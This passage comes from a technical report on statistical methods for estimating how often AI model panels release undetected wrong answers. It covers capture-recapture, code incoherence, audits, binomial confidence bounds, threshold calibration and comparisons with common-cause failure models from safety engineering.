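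The second reviewer's 60% rate on the first reviewer's list applies to all errors only if the second reviewer is equally likely to find the errors that the first one missed. If some errors are harder for everyone to see, the estimated total is too low. Suppose there are 100 errors, and 50 of them are too subtle for either reviewer to recognize. Of the other 50, the first reviewer finds 80% and the second finds 60%. They would still find 40 and 30 errors, with 24 in common, and the estimated total would still be 50, but they would have missed 54 errors instead of 4.

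Two AI reviewers may share this kind of blind spot, possibly with the panel too, which makes the estimate too low. Pairing an AI reviewer with a human expert, or with a check against source documents, makes the assumption of independence more plausible. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer looks for wrong figures and the other for wrong citations, because they will find few errors in common even if together they find nearly all of them.

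### Programs that disagree

For generated programs, disagreement gives a lower limit on the error rate without assuming independence. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes for that task give different outputs on a random input. If each input has only one correct output, at least one of the two programs must be wrong when their outputs differ. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the incoherence.

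The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran the programs on 1,000 inputs made by altering the supplied test cases. They used reference programs to determine the true error rates.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP (426 tasks) | HumanEval (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
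| Incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Lower limit on error | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Share of tasks with errors that showed disagreement | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks without disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The lower limit was correct but was only about a fifth to a quarter of the actual error. It is even less useful for estimating U, because undetected errors occur where outputs agree, and incoherence is zero there. The last row of the table is closer to what an operator needs, but computing it required reference programs. Some of the 18.7% may come from ambiguous task descriptions, where the programs implement a different interpretation from the reference.

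Generating more programs per task revealed more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks and ten detected 72%. Fifty detected 81% but required five times as much sampling as ten. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, worked about as well as adding programs. Ten programs detected 81% at a temperature of 1, compared with 54% at 0.2.

Ranking the 16 models by the number of tasks with any incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by the number of tasks with errors (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). An operator could therefore use incoherence to compare candidate models, even though it badly underestimates how often each one is wrong.

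### Restating the task

Another way to look for hidden errors is to change a task's form without changing its meaning and see whether the answer stays the same. Rewording a question may slightly change its meaning, so in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban used charts instead. A program drew each dataset in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting software, colors and fonts. All eight charts had the same correct answer because they showed the same data, so any disagreement among a model's eight answers came from the model. They tested three small vision models on 1,050 questions each.

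They measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC ranges from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1 for perfect separation. Agreement across the eight charts had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, on average about 0.10 higher than agreement among eight samples from the same chart.

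The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching the plotting software added 10 percentage points of disagreement, while changing the bar labels, which had the next largest effect, added 4. In an earlier version of the experiment, a software fault silently drew every chart with the same plotting software, and agreement wrongly appeared to be a worse signal than the model's own token probabilities.

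A model's votes can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if its errors concentrate on that answer, so a limit on this concentration gives a threshold for trusting agreement. If, on every question, the most common wrong answer makes up at most three quarters of all wrong answers, then no wrong answer can have more than 75% of the votes in the long run, and an answer with a larger share must be right. If all the wrong answers are the same, even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Applying a threshold therefore requires graded examples to measure how spread out the wrong answers are, and assumes that new questions are similar.

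Agreement also becomes less reliable if developers train a model to increase it. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model on its own most common answers. In all five runs, agreement rose on chart types left out of training, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points.

A panel could apply the same test by giving each member a different version of the task, although Khanbayov and Kurban tested only single models. Restating a task can reveal errors that depend on how it is presented, and the counter-evidence probes described earlier can reveal errors that change when a model sees new documents. Both methods miss mistaken beliefs that don't change when the task is restated or new documents are added.

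### Stable preferences and second models

Zhang and colleagues simulated independent votes to test how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers comes from stable preferences. For each run of 50 answers, they estimated the preferences from other runs of the same question, so no run was used to predict its own agreement.

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the leading wrong answer received about 87% of the votes in real runs and 79% in simulated ones. When the simulation instead spread wrong answers evenly over the options, that share was below 40%. Stable preferences explained less of the agreement on AIME. Preferences may also have varied from run to run, since the students who ran these tests wrote their own prompts. However, a simulation that included this variation predicted 1.4 to 2.1 times as much agreement as actually occurred, so it does not establish that the variation caused the remaining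 agreement.

If a preference is stable, taking more samples only measures it more precisely. The decomposition cannot estimate U in use because it starts by selecting runs known to be wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether other methods could find these errors. It classed an error as self-consistent if a model's default answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and had the same meaning. As models grew, self-consistent errors on science and general knowledge questions stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. A standard method that measures variation in meaning between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This gap is almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors by definition lack that variation.

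A second model helps because its self-consistent errors are often different. Qwen2.5-7B made 952 self-consistent errors on the science questions. Qwen2.5-14B made the same self-consistent error in 28.7% of those cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 15.9%. These figures probably understate how often a panel would agree on the error, because they count only cases where the second model gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Kim and colleagues measured a higher match rate, 60%, partly because they counted only questions that both models got wrong.

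Tan, Sun and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. On self-consistent errors, probes that used only the answering model had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86. Combining them with probes on a second model raised the AUROC to 0.81–0.93. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the combination raised it from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. All the probes needed graded answers for training.

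Pooling answers from several models requires no training. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divided about 40 samples per question among several models and compared the result with taking all the samples from one model. Among 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, pooling improved AUROC by an average of 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over the median member, and it beat the best member in 92% of the teams.

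These scores help an operator decide which answers to check first, but AUROC does not measure how many released answers are wrong, so two panels with the same AUROC can have very different values of U.

### Planting tasks with known answers

Labels cost money, but they remove the need to guess how errors depend on one another. An operator can mix tasks with known answers into the panel's normal work and count how often the panel releases a wrong answer to them. This estimates U for tasks of that kind if they go through the same prompts, document searches and discussion as real ones. Repeating the same planted tasks can also reveal a sudden change, for example after a provider updates a hosted model.

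The result is misleading if planted tasks differ from real ones, as they often do. Staff tend to choose tasks whose answers they can establish with confidence, and these may be easier. In the earlier example of routine and difficult requests, staff who planted only routine ones would measure a U of 0.5%, although the overall rate was 1.25%. Tasks from public question sets may also have been in the models' training data.

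For a panel of judges, the operator can plant wrong answers instead. If the judges reject 18 of 20 planted errors and 36 real ones, they catch an estimated 90% of errors. By the same arithmetic as in capture–recapture, there are then about 40 real errors, of which the judges missed 4. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones, but a reversed sign or an altered date may be much easier to spot than a plausible misunderstanding that the judges share.

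### Auditing released answers

A random audit avoids this problem by checking the panel's actual work. The operator draws a random sample of the panel's released answers and has someone establish the right answer to each task. The share of wrong answers in the sample directly estimates the accepted-answer error rate, because each released answer was equally likely to be sampled. This works however correlated the members are and however much the tasks vary in difficulty. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which develops a latent-class model for repeated AI judgments, acknowledges that a labeled random sample requires fewer assumptions when the goal is only an overall rate.

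Suppose a panel receives 10,000 tasks and releases 8,000 answers. If an audit of 500 released answers finds 10 wrong, the estimated accepted-answer error rate is 2%. Multiplying by the 80% coverage gives a U of 1.6%. The audited answers must be chosen at random, since a sample drawn from customer complaints or doubtful-looking answers would give a different rate. The next section covers how the sampling uncertainty depends on the size of the audit.

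The auditor's own mistakes then become the main weakness. If 2% of released answers are wrong, and the auditor misses 30% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the right ones, the audit will find an error rate of about 2.4% on average. A second check of every rejected answer would remove the false alarms but not the misses, lowering the reported rate to 1.4%. Even careful auditors can disagree, as did the two who checked the product labels described earlier.

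An auditor who works out the answer before seeing the panel's is less likely to accept a plausible mistake. If the auditor is another AI model, it may make the same mistakes as the panel, so the operator would first have to measure how often it accepts the panel's wrong answers, which again requires labels from another source.

Signals that cannot estimate U on their own can still make an audit more efficient. Suppose that 1,000 of the 8,000 released answers change when the operator restates the task. The operator audits 250 of these and finds 25 wrong, or 10%, then audits 250 of the other 7,000 and finds 2 wrong, or 0.8%. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives an estimated 156 wrong answers among the 8,000, or just under 2%. Dividing the 27 errors by the 500 audited answers would give 5.4%, because the audit oversampled the answers that changed.

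## How many test tasks a stated rate needs

Undetected errors are rare, so a test or an audit often finds few or none. A panel that releases no wrong answers on 100 test tasks could still have a U of 2%, because a panel with that rate would get the same result 13% of the time. The rate an operator can claim therefore depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of errors.

### The exact binomial bound

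Suppose an operator draws n tasks at random from a task class and finds k undetected errors. For any assumed true rate u, the binomial distribution gives the probability of finding k or fewer errors. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of u at which this probability is 5%. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the operator would find k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

If the test finds no errors, the bound has a simple form:

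(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the approximation is called the rule of three. The 95% confidence describes the method, which over many tests gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular panel meets its bound also depends on what the operator knew about the panel before the test.

Each error in the test raises the number of tasks that a claim needs:

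| Undetected errors found | Tasks needed to claim at most 1 in 1,000 | Tasks needed to claim at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The operator has to fix the number of tasks in advance. If the operator extends a test from 3,000 tasks to 4,700 whenever one error turns up in the first 3,000, a panel with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a nearly 8% chance of passing overall, up from 5%.

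A panel's true error rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for the panel to have a good chance of passing. A panel with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an error. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 1 in 30,000.

The same method gives these bounds for three published counts:

| Count | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
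| No unanimous errors on 530 mathematics problems (Liu, four models) | 0% | 0.56% |
| No all-wrong questions among 130 from GPQA, multiple choice (Chen, 52 models) | 0% | 2.3% |
| 17 all-wrong problems among 330 from MATH-500 (Chen, 67 models) | 5.2% | 7.6% |

Chen reports upper limits of 3% and 8.1% for the last two. These limits come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7. Liu's main results imply two unanimous errors, and counting them would raise the first bound from 0.56% to 1.2%.

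The GPQA bound applies to W for all 52 models together and does not limit U for a smaller panel.

### Upper limits for risk, lower limits for gain

A claim about risk needs the upper limit, because the true rate may be higher than the observed one. Chen uses the lower limit to calculate, before a router or voting system is built, the most it could gain. Accuracy cannot exceed 1 − W, so the cautious assumption is the lowest W consistent with the data.

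On MATH-500, the lower limit for W is 3.0%, and the best single model was right on 83.6% of problems. A vote, cascade or router could therefore improve on that model by at most 97.0 − 83.6 = 13.4 percentage points. If a gain of that size wouldn't justify the extra cost of combining the models, the operator can drop the idea. Using the upper limit of 8.1% would make the maximum gain appear to be only 8.3 points, and the operator might reject a system that was worth building. The calculation treats the best model's accuracy as known, though Chen notes that a confidence bound on that accuracy could be used instead.

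### Choosing an acceptance threshold

The binomial bound applies to a single acceptance rule fixed before the test. Operators usually want to compare several rules and use the one with the highest coverage among those that are safe enough. But if they try many rules on the same tasks, one may look safe by luck.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests. The models stay as they are, and the operator uses graded calibration tasks only to choose the threshold:

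1. Before looking at the results, list the candidate thresholds, set a target for the accepted-answer error rate, and set a tolerated chance that the procedure approves a threshold that misses the target.
2. For each threshold, count the released answers and the errors among them. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of that many errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the target.
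3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of thresholds tried. The operator may then use any of these.

Suppose a panel of five answers 500 calibration tasks. The target is an accepted-answer error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

| Members that must agree | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
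| At least four | 320 | 8 | 2.5% | 0.020 |
| At least three | 430 | 22 | 5.1% | 0.60 |

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the tolerated 5% by the number of thresholds. Each p-value must then be at most 0.017, and only the unanimity rule passes. Fixed-sequence testing often approves more thresholds. The operator orders them in advance, here from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. This approves the first two rules and raises coverage from 40% to 64%. If no threshold passes, the operator needs more data, a better panel or a looser target.

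Unlike some earlier methods, Learn-then-Test does not require the error rate to move in only one direction as the threshold loosens. This suits panels because their accepted-answer error rate can fall as coverage rises. To control U instead, the operator counts the same errors but uses all 500 tasks as the sample size. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives step-by-step instructions for the general method.

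A small calibration set can make the approved rule much stricter than necessary. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to unanimous medical answers with a target error rate of 15%, the approved rules released only about 55% of them, although releasing every unanimous MedQA answer would have given an error rate of 13.4%. That rate is so close to the target that even all 746 unanimous answers would give a p-value of about 0.12. Confirming at the 5% level that the rate is below the target would take about 1,400 answers.

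The guarantee assumes that calibration tasks and future tasks are independent draws from the same population. In the earlier example, a larger share of difficult requests raised U from 1.25% to 2.75%. If the operator had proved an upper bound of 2% before that change, it would be false afterwards, however many tasks the operator had used. Wang and colleagues set separate thresholds for unanimous and disputed questions. This protects against a change in the proportions of the two groups, but not against questions becoming harder within either group.

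### What spoils a bound

Errors in the answer key can make a low rate impossible to demonstrate. Suppose the key is wrong on 0.5% of tasks and a perfect panel is unanimously right on all of them. A test of 3,000 tasks will record about 15 undetected errors, and the upper bound will be 0.77% instead of the 0.1% that a correct key would give. A larger test would only bring the bound closer to 0.5%.

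Faulty test items have a similar effect. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), all twelve models, including three that scored above 67% overall, scored zero on one round of Bengali questions because the text was corrupted. Models that reasoned at length reached the answer that the corrupted text supported. Ding lists flawed items as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same confident wrong answers on GPQA. In Liu's GPQA test, removing the two marking errors from the six unanimous errors lowers the 95% upper bound on U from 5.9% to 4.6%.

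An operator who cannot recheck every answer marked wrong can start with those that recur most often. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models tested on Dutch word puzzles gave 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to review by hand. After finding valid alternatives among the answers of a few models, the researchers also reviewed every answer that occurred at least six times, expanded the key and rescored all the experiments. A panel is most likely to agree on recurring answers, so reviewing them should correct many cases in which a valid unanimous answer was counted as an error.

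That kind of review does not find errors that the key hides. If the key and the grader together catch only 70% of the panel's undetected errors, the upper bound from 3,000 tasks without a recorded error rises from 0.1% to 0.14%. If a member of the panel wrote the key, the grader may miss nearly all of the members' shared mistakes, which would make the bound worthless.

Related test tasks make the effective sample smaller than the number of tasks. Suppose 3,000 tasks consist of 300 templates with ten variants each, and the panel is either right on all ten variants or wrong on all ten. The test then provides only 300 independent results, so an error-free run gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. Tasks that share a source document or come from the same customer can have the same problem. The simplest remedy is to use one task from each group.

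Choosing a panel on the same tasks used to test it can make its error rate look lower than it is. A pool of 15 models contains 455 possible panels of three. If each had a true U of 0.2%, about one of them on average would make no undetected errors on the same 3,000 tasks. An operator who picked that panel and applied the rule of three would state an upper bound of 0.1%, half the true rate. A Bonferroni correction for 455 panels raises the number of error-free tasks needed from 3,000 to about 9,100. It takes fewer tasks to choose the panel on a small set and then test it on 3,000 new ones.

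If a model is updated after the test, the measured bound no longer applies to the panel. A brief recheck helps only if the change in U is large. If an update raises U from 0.1% to 0.5%, a recheck on 300 new tasks will still find no errors 22% of the time. Changing a prompt in response to a test failure also makes the old bound inapplicable. The changed panel needs to be tested on new tasks, because the operator made the change to fix a failure on the old ones.

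### Saving labels

To measure U, the operator needs to check only the released answers. A panel with 13% coverage releases about 390 answers on 3,000 tasks. If all 390 are right, the upper bound on U is 0.1%. The upper bound on the accepted-answer error rate is higher, at 0.77%, because its sample size is the 390 released answers rather than the 3,000 tasks. Getting that bound down to 0.1% would take more labels.

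The audit in the previous section found 10 errors in 500 released answers, so the observed accepted-answer error rate was 2%, with an upper bound of 3.4%. At 80% coverage, U is at most 2.7%. Four times as many labels with the same observed rate would lower the 3.4% bound to 2.6%, which cuts the margin above 2% by a little more than half.

Stratified sampling can narrow the margin without more labels if the operator can tell in advance which answers are more doubtful. Of the 8,000 released answers, 1,000 changed when the operator restated the task. If 10% of those are wrong and 0.8% of the others are, 250 labels in each group estimate the overall rate as precisely as about 640 labels drawn at random. The best division gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. With about 160 labels for the doubtful group and 340 for the other, the estimate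 is as precise as one from about 720 labels drawn at random.

This advantage disappears when the operator hopes to find no errors. With 250 correct answers from each group, the bound on the overall rate is 1.0%, because the larger group makes up seven-eighths of the answers but has only 250 labels. A random sample of 500 correct answers gives a bound of 0.6%. The operator should therefore divide the labels in proportion to group size for this kind of test.

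### Testing members separately

Testing each member alone and multiplying the results takes fewer tasks than testing the panel directly, but it is valid only if the members' errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer 3,000 tasks without an error, so that each has an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate. Multiplying the bounds gives one in a billion. Without independence, the three tests show only that W is no higher than the lowest member's error rate, which could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate of one in a billion directly would take about three billion tasks.

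*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives a similar example, in which three programs run once a second and each fails on one execution in a million. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they may not be independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

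A joint test with no shared failures does not prove that the models fail independently. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1% of tasks and wrong together on 0.1%, ten times the rate that independence implies. A test of 1,000 tasks will still show no joint errors 37% of the time. An operator who took this result as proof of independence would put the joint rate at 0.01%, but the test supports only an upper bound of 0.3%, by the rule of three.

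### Very low rates

Some safety-critical systems require failure rates too low for any feasible test to confirm. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

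Butler and Finelli also examine reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failure rates seen as programmers find and fix faults. For six experimental programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that must be fixed before the model predicts the required rate. Redundant versions do not avoid the problem, because the rate at which they fail together must itself be extremely low and still has to be measured.

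*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly found that testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice each support claims only up to some limit. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these often still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. The remaining options are to use the system with limited confidence, not to use it, or to openly accept a less demanding requirement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognizes this difficulty.

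AI panels that review contracts or medical questions are in one way easier to test than flight controls, because they can process test tasks much faster than real ones arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives only one input a day if each test takes a tenth of a second. But someone still has to establish the right answers. At ten minutes each, labeling 30,000 answers takes 5,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time.

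In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier argument and observed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. Doubt had therefore shifted to the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether an output is right. For an AI panel, the oracle is the answer key. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

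Conservative Bayesian inference can add evidence from outside the test. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which states how likely the assessor considers every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors can justify one. The conservative method, as described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), needs only a partial statement, such as 50% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable result.

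Suppose the claim is that U is at most b, and the assessor has prior confidence θ that it is at most a smaller rate ε. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n tasks without an error, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes this many tasks:

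| Prior confidence that U is at most 1 in 10,000 | Error-free tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 830 |

This method gives a probability for the claim itself, which Clopper–Pearson does not. But someone must justify the prior confidence, and 90% is hard to defend for an AI panel, given the record of shared errors. Extremely low rates also remain hard to demonstrate. If both rates in the example were a million times lower, even 90% prior confidence would leave 830 million tasks to test.

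The calculation also assumes that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao allowed for doubt about this and found cases in which a long error-free test eventually lowers confidence. Suppose a panel's failures come in very long runs, for instance because a document index breaks and stays broken. Even with an average failure rate of 0.1%, it could pass a test of any practical length about 99.9% of the time. A panel that fails independently on 0.01% of tasks would pass a 3,000-task test only 74% of the time. Passing is therefore evidence that a panel is of the first kind rather than the second, even though the first kind fails ten times as often. Drawing test tasks from many different days makes such runs easier to detect.

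An operator may care more about the next batch of tasks than about the long-run rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability of no failures in a future batch, given the assessor's partial beliefs and the test results. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that U is at most 1 in 10,000, the chance that the next 1,000 tasks contain no undetected error is at least 81%. After 3,000 error-free test tasks, it is at least 89%. The prior that gives this second bound puts the remaining 10% of its probability on a U of about 0.04%. At that rate, a panel would get through the 3,000 test tasks without an undetected error 30% of the time, but would make at least one in a third of 1,000-task batches.

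## From a measured rate to a risk budget

A risk budget starts from the harm an operator will tolerate in a given period and divides it among the ways it can arise. The operator can work backwards from the budget to find the highest acceptable U and the number of test tasks needed to demonstrate that rate.

### A worked budget

Suppose a panel receives 200,000 tasks a year and the operator will tolerate an average of one harmful error a year. On most tasks a wrong answer is only a nuisance, but 10% of tasks are consequential, meaning that a wrong answer does harm unless someone catches it. A later check catches 80% of the wrong answers that the panel releases and misses the other 20%. Then

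harmful errors per year = 200,000 × 0.10 × U × 0.20 = 4,000 × U

A limit of one harmful error a year requires U to be at most 1/4,000, or 0.025%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that U is no higher than this takes about 12,000 test tasks with no undetected errors. Liu's panel had a measured rate of 0.4% on MATH-500, which would mean 16 harmful errors a year.

The U in this formula is the rate on consequential tasks, so the test tasks have to come from that group. The tolerance is an average. If harmful errors occur independently at an average of one a year, 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any harmful error in a year can allow an average of only about 0.05 a year, and showing that the panel meets this limit takes about 234,000 clean test tasks.

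The budget should use the upper bound on U rather than the observed rate, because an operator who budgeted with observed rates could make a panel look safer by testing it less. If a test of 3,000 tasks finds no errors, the observed rate is zero and would use none of the budget, but the upper bound of 0.1% would mean four harmful errors a year. If a test of 1,000 tasks finds four errors, the observed rate of 0.4% would mean 16 harmful errors a year, but the upper bound of 0.91% would mean about 37.

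The later check's miss rate also needs an upper bound. If the 80% comes from a trial in which the check caught 40 of 50 errors, that bound is about 32%. The highest acceptable U then falls to about 0.016%, and the number of clean test tasks needed rises to about 19,000. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.

Tasks that the panel passes on to people also use up part of the budget, because people make mistakes too. With 80% coverage, people handle 4,000 consequential tasks a year. If they get 1% wrong and the same check catches 80% of their errors, they cause eight harmful errors a year, in addition to any from the panel. To stay within half the budget, they could get at most 0.06% of these tasks wrong. The panel's half would then allow a U of 0.0125%, and demonstrating that rate would take 24,000 clean test tasks.

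A stricter acceptance rule can therefore raise the system's total error rate. In the three-member example based on Liu's law, the unanimity rule had a U of 0.24% and sent 20.6% of tasks to people, while the majority rule had a U of 2.3% and sent 5%. If people get 5% of those tasks wrong, the total error rate is about 1.3% under unanimity and 2.5% under the majority rule. If they get 15% wrong, it is about 3.3% under unanimity and 3.1% under the majority rule. People may well find these tasks hard, since the models disagreed on them.

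### The mix of easy and hard tasks

An average U may not show which tasks the errors come from. Suppose U is 0.01% on easy tasks and 2% on hard ones, and 10% of tasks are hard.

| | Share of tasks | U | Contribution to overall U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Hard | 10% | 2% | 0.200% |
| All | 100% | | 0.209% |

Hard tasks account for 96% of the undetected errors. If they rise from 10% to 20% of the workload, the overall rate nearly doubles to 0.408%, although the panel has not changed. In the worked budget, harmful errors would rise from about 8 to 16 a year.

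That calculation assumes that consequential tasks are as likely to be hard as any others. If half of the consequential tasks are hard, U on them is about 1%, and the panel causes 40 harmful errors a year instead of the 8 an operator would expect from the overall rate.

Improving the panel on easy tasks would hardly lower the overall rate. If U on easy tasks stayed the same, U on hard tasks would have to fall from 2% to 0.16% to bring the overall rate down to 0.025%. Sending all the hard tasks to people would meet the budget only if those people got no more than 0.16% of them wrong.

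### A later check that misses the same cases

The 80% catch rate is just as sensitive to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the operator measured it by planting errors, four fifths of them in easy tasks, and the check caught 90% of the errors in easy tasks and 40% of those in hard ones, or 80% overall. But 96% of the panel's real undetected errors are on hard tasks, so the check would catch only about 42% of all the real ones. With 10% of tasks hard, the operator would budget for 8 harmful errors a year when the true number was 24.

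Ghanem and Al-Bander give the general formula for two reviewers, A and B, that miss a fault with probabilities p_A and p_B and whose misses have correlation ρ:

P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + ρ × √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

Let A be the panel and B the later check, where B misses a task if it would overlook an error in it. If p_A is 0.025%, p_B is 20% and the misses are uncorrelated, both miss on 0.005% of tasks. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 0.0113%, which increases the panel's harmful errors from one a year to 2.3. Such a small correlation matters because the panel's error rate is so low. At a correlation of about 0.03, the highest possible with these two rates, the check misses every error the panel makes.

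Ideally the operator would measure the catch rate on the panel's own undetected errors, but a panel that has just passed 12,000 tests without one has none to measure it on. Wrong answers given by most but not all members are probably a better substitute than planted errors. The operator can also test the panel and the check together. The budget allows the combined system to let through one error in 20,000 consequential tasks, and showing that it meets this limit takes 60,000 tests without an undetected error. Assuming the 80% catch rate saves 48,000 of those tests, but if the true rate is lower, the system may exceed the budget.

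A check that misses the same errors as the panel can raise the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the check rejects 100 right answers but none of the wrong ones. The error rate then rises from 1.0% (10 of 1,000) to 1.1% (10 of 900).

### The beta factor in IEC 61508

Engineers who design redundant safety equipment have long budgeted for common-cause failures, usually with the beta factor, β, from the common-shock model. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ.

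If two emergency valves each fail to close one time in 1,000 and β is 5%, both fail about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls. A draft of its sixth part (IEC, 1997) gives a checklist for estimating β. Designers earn points for each protective measure: 2 if different people designed the channels without communicating, 7 if the channels use different electrical technologies, and 20 if the system has passed tests for conditions such as vibration and humidity. The total score corresponds to a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic system, which processes the signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators.

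Frequent self-tests improve the score because a common cause seldom disables every channel at once. If a shared cooling fan fails, one channel will probably overheat before the others, and a self-test can shut the system down in time. In one of the draft's examples, a system with diverse channels has a β of 2%. With good self-tests, β falls to 0.5% for the failures those tests can detect. An AI panel has no obvious equivalent, since all its members may give the same wrong answer at once.

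### The comparison with AI panels

In their September 2026 audit paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate β for AI models from different developers. They start from Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44, and assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two reviewers with that correlation both miss 4.9% of faults. In the common-shock model, this happens if a shared factor causes both to miss 4.6% of faults and each independently misses 5.6% of the rest. The shared factor then accounts for 46% of each reviewer's misses, so β is 0.46. Ghanem and Al-Bander contrast this with the 0.005 to 0.05 that they say IEC 61508 expects of diverse programmable electronics.

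The two figures measure different things. The IEC checklist covers only hardware. The 1997 draft calls modelling software failures impracticable and warns against using the method for a failure rate that includes them. The annex in the published edition still concerns "hardware-related common cause failures" (IEC, 2010). Models that share a misconception are more like programs that share a design fault than circuits that overheat together.

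Redundant programs therefore offer a fairer comparison. The published averages from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with student-written programs imply that when one program failed on an input, a second also failed on it about 2% of the time. In the 2026 repetition with coding agents, this rate was about 14%, or roughly 30% without the one very unreliable program. For Ghanem and Al-Bander's reviewers, it is 49%. By this measure, the student-written programs fell within the IEC range, but the AI-written programs did not.

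The IEC range also covers logic systems in general, not only diverse ones. Diverse channels earn extra points on the checklist, so their β should be towards the lower end of the range. Using a lower β would make the gap larger.

However, the checklist values may be too optimistic even for hardware. According to the 1997 draft, they rest on engineering judgment because no data existed to calibrate them. Hauge and colleagues later reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and recommended a β of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. They did not estimate β for logic systems, so their data do not directly test the range Ghanem and Al-Bander cite.

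The field estimates are uncertain too. Of 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, 13 occurred in three shared events. Hauge and colleagues obtained a β of 24%, 13% or 18% from the same failures, depending on the formula.

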